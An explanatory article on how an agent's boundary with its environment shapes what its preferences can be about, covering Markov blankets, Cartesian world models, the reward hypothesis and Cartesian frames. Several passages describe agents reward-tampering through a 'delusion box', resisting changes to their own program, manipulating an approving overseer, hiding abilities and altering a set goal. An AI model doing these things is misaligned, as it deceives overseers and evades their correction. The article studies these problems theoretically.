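# Blankets and boundaries in formal models of agents: how separating an agent from its world constrains its preferences

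## What is an agent's boundary, and why would it affect what the agent wants?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People, animals, firms and robots are the usual examples. To describe an agent mathematically, a modeller lists variables (the temperature of a room, the angle of an arm, the contents of a memory) and decides which of them belong to the agent. The agent's boundary is the rule that sorts these variables into those inside the agent and those outside it, and in some models it leaves a few in between. The environment is everything the rule does not assign to the agent.

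Agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are in general, has produced several competing rules for separating an agent from its world. The choice of rule may affect what an agent can prefer, because preferences have to be about something, and modellers usually describe that something in terms that depend on where the boundary is drawn.

### The loop between agent and environment

Most models of agents divide time into steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and returns an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the environment also sends back a reward, a number whose long-run total the agent tries to maximize. The agent's policy is a function from the history so far to the next action. The environment is a function from that history and the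 latest action to the next observation, or to a probability for each possible observation.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is about as pure a case as exists of an agent separated from its environment. It holds a probability distribution over every computable environment and picks actions with high expected reward under that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, compares AIXI to a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels.

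Nobody had to discover that Alexei and the game are separate. The story starts that way, and so does the loop: the modeller names two parties and the signals that pass between them, and everything later in the mathematics takes the division for granted. (*Embedded Agency* is mostly about the harder case of embedded agents, which are parts of the world they act on and have no well-defined channels of input and output.)

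The modeller has considerable freedom in choosing where to draw an agent's boundary. The actions of someone driving a car could be pressure on the pedals, torque at the tyres, twitches of the leg muscles, or decisions about where to go. A common convention in reinforcement learning places outside the agent anything it cannot change at will. By that convention, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so does the circuit that computes its reward, even if they are all inside its casing. But this is a convention for setting up tasks, and engineers move the boundary when the task changes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

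### Preferences, utility and what they range over

A preference relation on a set X is a collection of comparisons between members of X, where x ≽ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y. Economists normally require that the agent can compare any two members of X and that the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A utility function u assigns a number to each member of X so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

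The set X is the domain of the preferences. It could contain observations (the images from a camera), states of the world (where the furniture really is), or whole histories (everything that happens from the first step to the last). This choice determines what the agent can care about. For example, a utility function on camera images has to give the same number to two rooms that produce the same image.

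Agents can rarely choose an outcome directly. An action can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities, and its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An action that yields utility 10 with probability 0.3 and utility 2 with probability 0.7 has expected utility 4.4, which is higher than that of an action guaranteed to yield 4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences over such gambles satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Two of the axioms are the requirements above, that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences are transitive. The other two are continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as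 good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two options does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The resulting utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. If a bad, a middling and a good outcome have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1, the agent is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the good one and a 40% chance of the bad one. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 11 and 15. The gamble's expected utility is now 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, so the agent is still indifferent. The two functions describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A utility of 11 therefore means nothing by itself, and adding or comparing two agents' utilities requires some further rule.

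Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places no restriction on what the outcomes are. They can be sums of money, the health of a stranger or the state of a distant star. The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given, and modelers usually draw that set from the model itself, letting the agent rank either its observations or the states of the environment. A boundary chosen for convenience can therefore become part of the account of what the agent wants.

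### Independence, information and causes

The constructions that try to find a boundary, instead of stipulating one, rely on a small stock of ideas from probability and causal modelling.

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when anyone who knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z). Across a primary school, for example, children with bigger feet read better, but the correlation almost disappears among children of the same age.

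Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In bits, it is I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], summed over all pairs of values. A fair coin toss and an accurate report of it share one bit, while two separate tosses share none. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and otherwise measures how strongly they still depend on each other.

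The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. If a coin is fair but the code assumes heads three times in four, the average is about 0.21 extra bits per toss. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, so the KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. The mutual information between X and Y is the KL divergence of their true joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent.

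None of these quantities says what causes what. For that, modellers use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects and no way to follow the arrows back to where one started. Air pressure, for example, has one arrow to the reading on a barometer and another to the chance of a storm. (The agent–environment loop fits this format once every time step gets its own copy of the variables, so that today's action points to tomorrow's observation.)

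Data alone often can't determine which way the arrows point. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026), a survey of statistical tests, goes through the three-variable cases. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, so no test of independence can tell them apart. Only the collider, X → Z ← Y, can be distinguished, because X and Y start out independent and become dependent once Z is known.

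An intervention can settle questions that observation cannot. It sets a variable from outside and overrides the variable's usual causes, which amounts to deleting the arrows that point into it. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm", the weather stays the same, although the needle normally predicts the weather quite well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human action. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their subject as the science of understanding what interventions lead to. A causal model also goes beyond prediction by implying answers to counterfactual questions about what would have happened otherwise, as the encyclopedia's entry *Causal Models* explains.

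The direction of influence across an agent's boundary distinguishes observations from actions. The world affects the agent through observations, and the agent affects the world through actions. Facts about independence may not be enough to determine the direction of influence.

### Pearl's Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), he wanted to identify every variable that bears on inference about some chosen "internal" variables. Given the values of the blanket variables, the internal variables are independent of everything outside the blanket. In a causal graph, a single node's blanket consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its arrows point to) and its children's other parents.

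Averin and colleagues draw a five-node graph: A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, D → E. In a standard textbook example that fits this graph, A is the season, B is whether the garden sprinkler ran, C is whether it rained, D is whether the path is wet, and E is whether the path is slippery. The blanket of B is {A, C, D}, which consists of B's parent (A), its child (D), and that child's other parent (C). E is outside the blanket.

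The algebra shows why. The probability of all five values together is a product with one factor per node:

P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A) · P(D | B, C) · P(E | D).

To find the probability of B given the other four, divide this product by its sum over the possible values of B. The factors P(A), P(C | A) and P(E | D) do not contain B, so they cancel, and what remains is

P(B | A, C, D, E) = P(B | A) · P(D | B, C) / Σ_b P(b | A) · P(D | b, C).

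The sprinkler's blanket excludes E because, once an observer knows that the path is wet, learning that it is also slippery adds nothing about the sprinkler. The blanket includes rain, though no arrow joins it to the sprinkler, because both are possible causes of the same wet path. If the path is wet and it did not rain, the sprinkler is more likely to be the cause.

Some statisticians call any set that does this screening a Markov blanket and reserve "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set. This sense of "boundary" is narrower than the one at the start of this section.

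The same procedure works for any other node or group of nodes. The blanket of E is D, the blanket of A is B and C, and the blanket of D and E together is also B and C. Someone must therefore choose which nodes are inside before applying Pearl's definition. The definition then gives the blanket around those nodes, whether they describe a slippery path or an animal. A Friston blanket, named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a Markov blanket that theorists split into sensory and active states and interpret as the physical edge of a thing. *The empire strikes back* (2021) defends this usage against its critics.

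### A person with a cane

Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, asked whether the self of a blind person walking with a cane begins at the tip of the cane, at the handle, or somewhere in the middle. Abel and colleagues recall that the physicist Niels Bohr used a similar example, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or not, depending on the activity.

Put the boundary at the hand and then at the tip, and the lists come out as follows.

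| | Boundary at the hand | Boundary at the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The person | The person and the cane |
| Observation | Pressure and vibration in the palm | Contact between the tip and the ground |
| Action | Pushes and turns of the handle | Sweeps and taps of the tip |
| Environment | The cane, the pavement, the kerb | The pavement, the kerb |
| Possible objects of preference | A steady feel in the palm; a sound cane; a clear path | Firm ground at the tip; a clear path; a sound cane only if the agent can have preferences about its own state |

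Suppose the cane cracks. If the agent's boundary is at the hand, the crack is an event in the environment, and the person can dislike it as they would a hole in the pavement. If the boundary is at the cane's tip, the crack is a change in the agent, and a utility function defined on environment states doesn't cover it. The modeller then needs another explanation if the person has the cane mended. The agent may have preferences about its own condition, or it may want only a clear path and mend the cane as a means to that.

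Whether moving the boundary changes what the person wants depends on what the utility function ranks. If it ranks complete histories of person, cane and street together, the ranking is the same wherever the boundary falls. If it ranks only observations, it ranks vibrations in the palm under one boundary and contacts at the tip under the other. These don't always match, since a cracked cane, for instance, can buzz in the palm even when the tip is on smooth ground.

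Bateson called the question of where the self begins nonsense. The stick is part of a circuit that runs from street to stick to hand to brain and back, the whole circuit determines how the person walks, and any line across it cuts it. That is a good reason to doubt that the true edge of the self is at either the palm or the tip of the stick. It is a weaker reason against drawing a line in a model, since the model still includes what crosses the line in both directions, as observations and actions. Someone who studies gait may want the line at the tip, and someone who designs handles will want it at the palm.

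The convenient place to draw an agent's boundary may also change with practice. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, someone new to using a cane plausibly attends to the handle, while an experienced user attends to the kerb.

### Three questions to keep apart

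A modeller can specify the domain of an agent's preferences, meaning what those preferences can be about, before the agent does anything. Suppose the agent is a person walking down a street with a cane. If the domain is states of the street, the walker can prefer a granite kerb to a concrete one, even if the two feel identical through the cane. The walker can't have that preference if the domain is sensations in the palm, because both kerbs produce the same sensation.

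An agent may have preferences that its choices never reveal. The walker who prefers granite may never face a decision that depends on that preference, and will then behave exactly like a walker who does not care. Observers also face a more general problem. Abel and colleagues cite a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which shows that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Observers can therefore use behaviour to narrow down a system's preferences only if they make further assumptions, such as a bias towards simple explanations.

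Finally, the boundary affects which system a preference is attributed to. This is easier to see with a guide dog than with a cane, because a cane doesn't want anything. The handler wants to reach the shop, the dog may want a biscuit, and an observer who models the two as a single walker could say that the pair wants to stay out of traffic. Even after fixing the domain and recording every turn and stop, the observer would still have to decide whether a given preference belongs to the handler, the dog or the pair.

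## Which variables can an agent's preferences be about?

Once a model has a boundary, the agent's utility function can rank what lies outside the agent, what lies inside it, or the signals that pass between them. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), an essay by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, examines how the choice among these options affects what the agent does. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

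### Four kinds of variable and four maps

Xu and Hubinger start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment. They take out the reward and the discount rate (which makes later rewards count for less) and add internal states. The result is a Cartesian world model, which has four sets of variables: environment states E, observations O, internal states I and actions A. Four maps link them, where ΔX stands for the set of probability distributions over X:

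- observe: E → ΔO, the chance of each observation in each environment state
- orient: O × I → ΔI, how an observation changes the internal state
- decide: I → A, what the agent does in each internal state
- execute: E × A → ΔE, how an action changes the environment

For example, the internal state of a heating controller in a cold room is the belief that the room is cold. The map *decide* turns this belief into the action of switching on the heat. Then *execute* gives the room's new temperature, *observe* gives the sensor's reading of it, and *orient* updates the belief. In the formal definition, the world model contains the four sets and every map except *decide*, because the agent has to choose that map.

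A modeller can turn any POMDP into a Cartesian world model by making the internal states all the beliefs the agent could hold about its environment and having orient update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The reverse translation can fail, because a POMDP agent has infinitely many possible beliefs, while an agent in a Cartesian world model may have only finitely many internal states (one of Xu and Hubinger's examples has a megabyte of memory). Xu and Hubinger call this a technicality. For studying preferences, the more useful difference is that an agent in a Cartesian world model can value its own internal states, which an ordinary reward function over environment states and actions leaves out.

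### Four kinds of utility function

At each time t, the model has an environment state, an internal state, an action and an observation. The utility function takes some of these four, together with t, and returns a number. The agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers over time.

An environment-based agent assigns utility to environment states. Xu and Hubinger's examples are a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and utilitarians who place no value on themselves. Most agents in the literature are of this type. An internal-based agent cares about its own condition, like a "meditation bot" that wants only inner peace. An observation-based agent cares about what it perceives. It might build itself a perfect virtual reality or, if human, gladly enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant illusions for life. An action-based agent cares about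 what it does, regardless of the consequences. One example is "Twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch. Xu and Hubinger also include deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong in themselves.

Real preferences are often about more than one type of variable. For example, a utilitarian who refuses to lie, even for a good result, has a utility function over both environment states and actions.

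The model adds up utility step by step, so some preferences don't fit it directly. For example, someone who wants a room to warm up gradually cares about the difference between one state and the next. To represent this preference, the modeller can store the previous temperature in the current state or define utility over whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines utility over histories for AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser. This version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function of its complete history of interaction, where continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make little difference to utility.

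They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent may press a button once. Pressing it at step n is worth n/(n + 1), and never pressing it is worth nothing. Pressing it one step later is always better, but never pressing it is worst, so no policy is optimal.

A utility function over histories may also have to rank histories that stop. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers predict the start of a history and then nothing more, and one can read the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action pays 1 at every step and another pays 2 but carries a 50% chance, each time, of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. If the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the safe action is worth 1 in total. The risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64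 + …) = 2/3. This calculation gives no value to anything after the end, so an agent that attached some value to having ended might choose differently. (Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for reading the missing probability as death, and they also develop a reading on which it represents ignorance.)

### A heater and a sticker

Suppose the heating controller has two options. It can switch on the heat, which brings the room to 20 degrees with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it cold. The sensor reads correctly in both cases. Or it can put a sticker over the sensor, which makes the sensor always read 20 but leaves the room cold. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

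| Utility of 1 for | Kind of variable | Heating | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading of 20 | Observation | 0.9 | 1 |
| A room at 20 | Environment state | 0.9 | 0 |
| A belief that the room is at 20, copied from the reading | Internal state | 0.9 | 1 |
| The same belief, formed with a memory of the sticker | Internal state | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switching on the heat | Action | 1 | 0 |

The agent that values readings chooses the sticker, and the agent that values the state of the room chooses the heat. Both know the same facts and correctly predict what each option leads to. The internal-based agent could choose either, depending on whether its orient map lets it remember what it did.

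An agent can also care about both the reading and the room. If the reading has weight w and the room has weight 1 − w, heating is still worth 0.9, while the sticker is worth w. The agent therefore heats the room unless w is greater than 0.9.

However, choosing environment states as the domain doesn't guarantee that the agent will heat the room. The sensor is part of the environment too, so a utility function over environment states could give 1 to every state in which the sensor shows 20. Any utility function over observations has an equivalent over environment states, which gives each state the average utility of the observations it produces. The reverse does not hold, since two states that produce the same observations can have different utilities. The wider domain makes it possible for an agent to care about the room, but the designer still has to choose a utility function that depends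 on the room's temperature.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study a general form of the sticker. Their agents resemble AIXI, except that everything they perceive first passes through a "delusion box", a function d: O → O that turns the environment's observation into the one the agent receives. The agent writes this function as part of each action, and the box initially changes nothing.

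A reinforcement-learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, can program the box to return a reward of 1 forever. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. Using the box is better once

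p > p·r̄ + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes 0.67. If it brings 0.9, as with the heater, the threshold is about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with each step of delay. It can have the box output the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that takes three steps and real success takes eight, the box is worth using once p passes 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next observation, can have the box output something predictable. Both agents have to replace their observations of the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave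 the rest of its observations intact.

The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses about the world, and observations it wrote itself rule out few. So it has no lasting use for the box, even though its utility, like that of the other three, depends only on its history of interaction. The sticker problem therefore requires both a utility function that depends only on the agent's side of the boundary and high-scoring observations that the agent can write in advance.

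As Ring and Orseau point out, most of these results are informal arguments. The results also assume that the agent has explored enough for its estimate of p to be as high as each argument requires. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its program intact. So even an agent with no preferences about its environment may work hard to stop the environment from interfering with it.

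### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a way around the delusion box and illustrates it with his dogs. He cares whether they are happy, but he cannot see or hear them as he writes, so he judges this from his mental model of them, in which they are probably resting in the kitchen.

A model-based agent calculates utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the hidden histories z that could lie behind what it has seen:

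u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets utility 1 when its last guess matches the variable, and 0 otherwise. By watching the variable, the agent can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, which gives an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it fills its sensor with invented data, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent has a reason to keep its sensor working because accurate estimates help it get what it values.

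As Hibbard acknowledges, that reason no longer applies once an agent in a deterministic environment has learned an accurate model, because the agent doesn't need to keep observing. He supports his argument with two worked examples but no general proof. The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned a model that might contain it. "John Smith is healthy" is useful only if the learned model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

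Hibbard proves that such an agent won't replace its utility function with an easier one, provided that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the new utility function by its current one, which assigns low utility to living in delusion.

Suppose that the heating controller has a model-based utility function and knows what a sticker does. If it covers the sensor itself, its model still contains a cold room, so the sticker has an expected utility of 0. But if somebody else covers the sensor overnight, the controller's model will contain a warm room and the pipes may freeze. Hibbard accepts on a web page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that his agents need accurate models, but replies that agents with inaccurate ones will have much simpler problems first. For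 instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true but only partly answers the problem, because the covered sensor hides the evidence that would correct the controller's model, whereas the person could discover his mistake by looking at the pistol again.

Hibbard's utility function still takes the agent's own history as its input. This history includes actions, so the function can assign different utilities to "heat, then a reading of 20" and "sticker, then a reading of 20".

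### Subjective and objective goals

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) classifies goals by whose histories they rank. A subjective goal is a preference relation over histories of the agent's observations and actions (strictly, over probability distributions on finite histories). An objective goal ranks the histories that a designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent does, and rewards the agent based on those observations.

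The heating controller's goal is subjective if it concerns the controller's own readings and actions, and objective if the owner of the house rewards the controller according to a second thermometer. "Objective" is a slightly loose term, since the goal still concerns somebody's observations, and a sticker on the second thermometer would fool the owner. But the owner can have the controller pursue distinctions that its own sensor cannot register. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the limit on the subjective case. If an agent only ever receives a stream of observations, what it wants must show in how it steers that stream.

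Bowling and colleagues use these definitions to examine the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. They look for the exact conditions under which this is true, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These already give a utility function u over histories. One could define the reward for each new step as the amount by which it raises u, but calculating that reward might require remembering everything that happened before.

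A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and for this the preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be one step (an observation and an action), let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A mean t followed by A. For some discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
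- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, the axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t). Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, t carries a reward of 1, and γ(t) = 0.9. Then t·A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and t·B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4. Each gamble has an expected utility of 13.6/1.9, or about 7.16.

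Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where t is a step, h is the history that follows it, r is a Markov reward, γ is a discount that can depend on the step, and the empty history has utility 0. The result also holds for objective goals if the designer's observations replace the agent's steps.

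The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Someone who likes variety may want coffee after tea and tea after coffee. The first preference requires u(coffee) > u(tea) and the second requires the opposite, so no reward that depends only on the latest drink can represent both. If each step also records the previous drink, a reward can represent both. So whether a goal can be represented by a reward can depend on which variables the modeller includes in a step.

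Independence fails for goals with a budget. Suppose a household wants as much comfort as possible with an expected heating cost of at most 3. Plan A gives comfort 4 at cost 2, and plan B gives comfort 10 at cost 6, so the household prefers A because B breaks the budget. Now suppose each plan is mixed half and half with one that gives no comfort and costs nothing. The mixture with A gives comfort 2 at cost 1, and the mixture with B gives comfort 5 at cost 3. Both are within the budget, so the household prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for goals with constraints in general.

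Completeness also restricts an agent's preferences. It allows the agent to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but not to have no view on how justice compares with mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a reward function has excluded incomparable and incommensurable goals, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that an agent prefers one policy to another if, for all histories beyond some length, it prefers those that the first policy produces. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice, but only one of several. Under this rule, two policies that produce the same histories rank equally, even if they would lead to different actions in a situation that never arises.

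### Preferences over the maps themselves

Some people care about what they would do in situations that never arise. A judge may want to be someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. In Xu and Hubinger's terms, this is a structural preference because it concerns the decide map rather than any particular state, observation or action.

A structural agent's utility function assigns a number to the whole world model, including the decide map, and the agent adopts the decide map with the highest utility. The agent can also have preferences about the other three maps: observe, orient and execute. Its choice of decide doesn't change these maps within the model, so preferences about them alone give it no reason to choose one decide map over another.

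Xu and Hubinger became interested in structural agents because of cases like an AI system that picks actions to maximise a human overseer's approval. Such a system may try to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a high rating. A structural version adopts the decision rule that the overseer would rate most highly. The overseer would presumably give an openly manipulative rule a low rating, but the system could still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

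To score a rule for answering questions, one has to decide how much each question counts. If the weights come from the questions people ask, the system may score higher by hiding its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions.

A conditional agent has a utility function that depends on something it finds out. Xu and Hubinger's "imprinting-bot" imitates the first thing it sees. They also describe a simple value learner, which watches a person, infers what that person wants, and adopts the result as its own utility function over environment states. The utility function can also depend on facts about how the world works. Someone who values three-dimensional arrangements of matter, and then learns that space has four dimensions, may need a new utility function because the old one assigns no value to four-dimensional states.

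A conditional agent's preferences are a function that takes a dial setting and returns a utility function over temperatures. This is mathematically equivalent to a single utility function over pairs of dial setting and temperature. But suppose the owner has set the dial to 21, and the heater can reach 21 degrees with probability 0.7 and 18 degrees with probability 0.95. An agent with ordinary preferences over pairs, which assigns utility 1 when the room matches the dial and 0 otherwise, will turn the dial down to 18, even though the owner wanted it to take the setting as given, because this raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.95.

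Xu and Hubinger sketch a possible solution, which is to require the agent to treat the condition as certain, so that the dial could not have been set to anything else. They say that they remain confused about what the problem implies, and they leave open how to get an agent to believe that it has no control over its inputs. (They also leave open what a structural agent would do on learning that nature contains no boundary around it.)

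### Whether behaviour shows the type

Xu and Hubinger claim that one usually cannot tell which type of utility function an agent has by watching it. In their example, Alice cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. An observation-based Alice would also refuse if she intensely disliked the sight of herself entering it, so the refusal is weaker evidence than it seems that Alice cares about more than her observations. Similarly, an internal-based Alice could refuse mind-altering drugs because she hated the state of having decided to take them. If Alice gives her life for someone she loves, she may attach immense utility to the act of saving a loved one she believes is in danger.

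The general recipe is to write down what the agent would do, given its observations and internal states, and then choose a utility function that makes each of those actions the best available. This is easy for a structural agent. The utility function assigns 1 to the action that the agent's decide map selects in each internal state, assigns 0 to all others, and counts only the present step. An agent that maximises this function over internal states and actions behaves exactly like the structural agent, although it values different things.

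There are exceptions, though the ones Xu and Hubinger give need some correction. Suppose the environment consists of one switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. If the agent flips it at every step, they infer that the agent isn't purely environment-based, because an agent that preferred one position would leave the switch there. They note that the inference fails if the agent is indifferent between the positions. It also fails if utility can depend on the time, which their definition allows, because an agent that wants the switch on at odd steps and off at even steps will flip it at every step.

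The essay's second exception is an agent that keeps looping through several internal states when it could have stayed in one. Such an agent can't be maximising the value of its internal states alone, since staying in the best one would score higher. A commenter objected that a utility function of zero everywhere is also consistent with loops. The reply conceded the point and added the assumption that no two courses of events have the same utility.

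The heater is a clearer exception if the agent can also do nothing, which guarantees a cold reading. An agent that cares only about the two possible readings will choose the sticker if it prefers 20 and do nothing if it prefers cold. Heating could produce either reading, so its expected utility lies between those of the other two options. An agent that heats the room is therefore not maximising utility over the readings, unless it is indifferent between them. This exception depends on the agent observing only the reading. If a camera also showed it the sticker, an agent with preferences only about its observations could heat the room because it prefers not to see the sticker.

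This explanation is possible but contrived, which Xu and Hubinger count against it. They propose calling an agent environment-based when that is the simplest description of its behaviour. Alice's ordinary preferences about the world are enough to explain her refusal, whereas the observation-based explanation has to add a special dislike for each kind of illusion she turns down. Xu and Hubinger do not give a precise measure of simplicity, but they expect that one exists.

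Choosing the simplest description doesn't always settle what an agent's preferences are about. A thermostat responds only to the temperature right beside its sensor, so it seems a stretch to say it has a goal for the whole room. But each of its readings corresponds to exactly one internal state, so its preference can be described as being about either the reading or the internal state, and the two descriptions are equally simple. If an agent actually calculates with a utility function, the remaining option is to look inside it and see which variables the calculation uses.

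## Which preferences can show in an agent's choices?

A preference stays hidden if none of the agent's decisions depends on it, as with the walker's preference for granite kerbs. To say exactly which preferences stay hidden, we need a description of what an agent could do that assumes nothing about what it wants, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) provides one.

### Options in a table

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the result is the world a · e. A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in every cell.

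Garrabrant's main example is a person who either carries an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), on a day when it either rains (r) or is sunny (s). There are four worlds:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

Game theorists write two-player games in the same form, but with payoffs in the cells instead of worlds.

A Cartesian frame doesn't include the observations and actions that a Cartesian world model starts with, so Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) derives substitutes for them from the frame's matrix. It replaces an agent's outputs with the facts that the agent can force to be true or false, so the modeller doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

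### Control and observation

A property of the world, such as "it rains", is a set S of worlds, in this case {ur, nr}. Garrabrant defines four things that an agent may be able to do with such a set:

- S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, so that the agent has an option a with a · e in S for every e.
- S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.
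- S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't.

In the frame above, the person controls whether they have an umbrella and observes only the trivial properties (the empty set and the whole of W). If they look out of the window before deciding, they gain two more options: carrying the umbrella only if it rains, and carrying it only if it is sunny. With all four rows, rain is observable. The person also controls a new property, {ur, ns}, which is having an umbrella exactly when it rains.

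This definition of observing is strict. If the person's only options were "always carry", "never carry" and "carry if it rains", rain would not be observable, because no row combines "never" in the rain with "always" in the sun. So a person who could not bring themselves to carry an umbrella only on sunny days doesn't count as observing rain, even if they can see the weather.

Garrabrant proves that no set is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option. The proof relies on the fact that if a set S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose that in some column a₀ leads into S and a₁ leads out of it. Since S is observable, the agent must have an option that copies a₁ if the result is in S and copies a₀ if it isn't. But if that option leads into S, it must match a₁, which leads out, and if it leads out, it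 must match a₀, which leads in, so no such option can exist. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter, likens the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false".

The rest is quick. A controllable set has one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside it. These rows cross every column, so every column is mixed, and the set can't be observable. (With no columns at all, an agent with at least one option controls and observes every set trivially, which is why the theorem needs the condition.)

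An agent observes something, in the sense used here, if it can make its choice depend on it, which is not quite the same as being able to see it. At one extreme, a powerless bystander has a single row and observes everything, because a policy that depends on the facts only has to copy the one thing the bystander does anyway. At the other extreme, an agent facing a single column controls every property that holds in some of its worlds and not in others, but observes only properties that hold in all of its worlds or in none.

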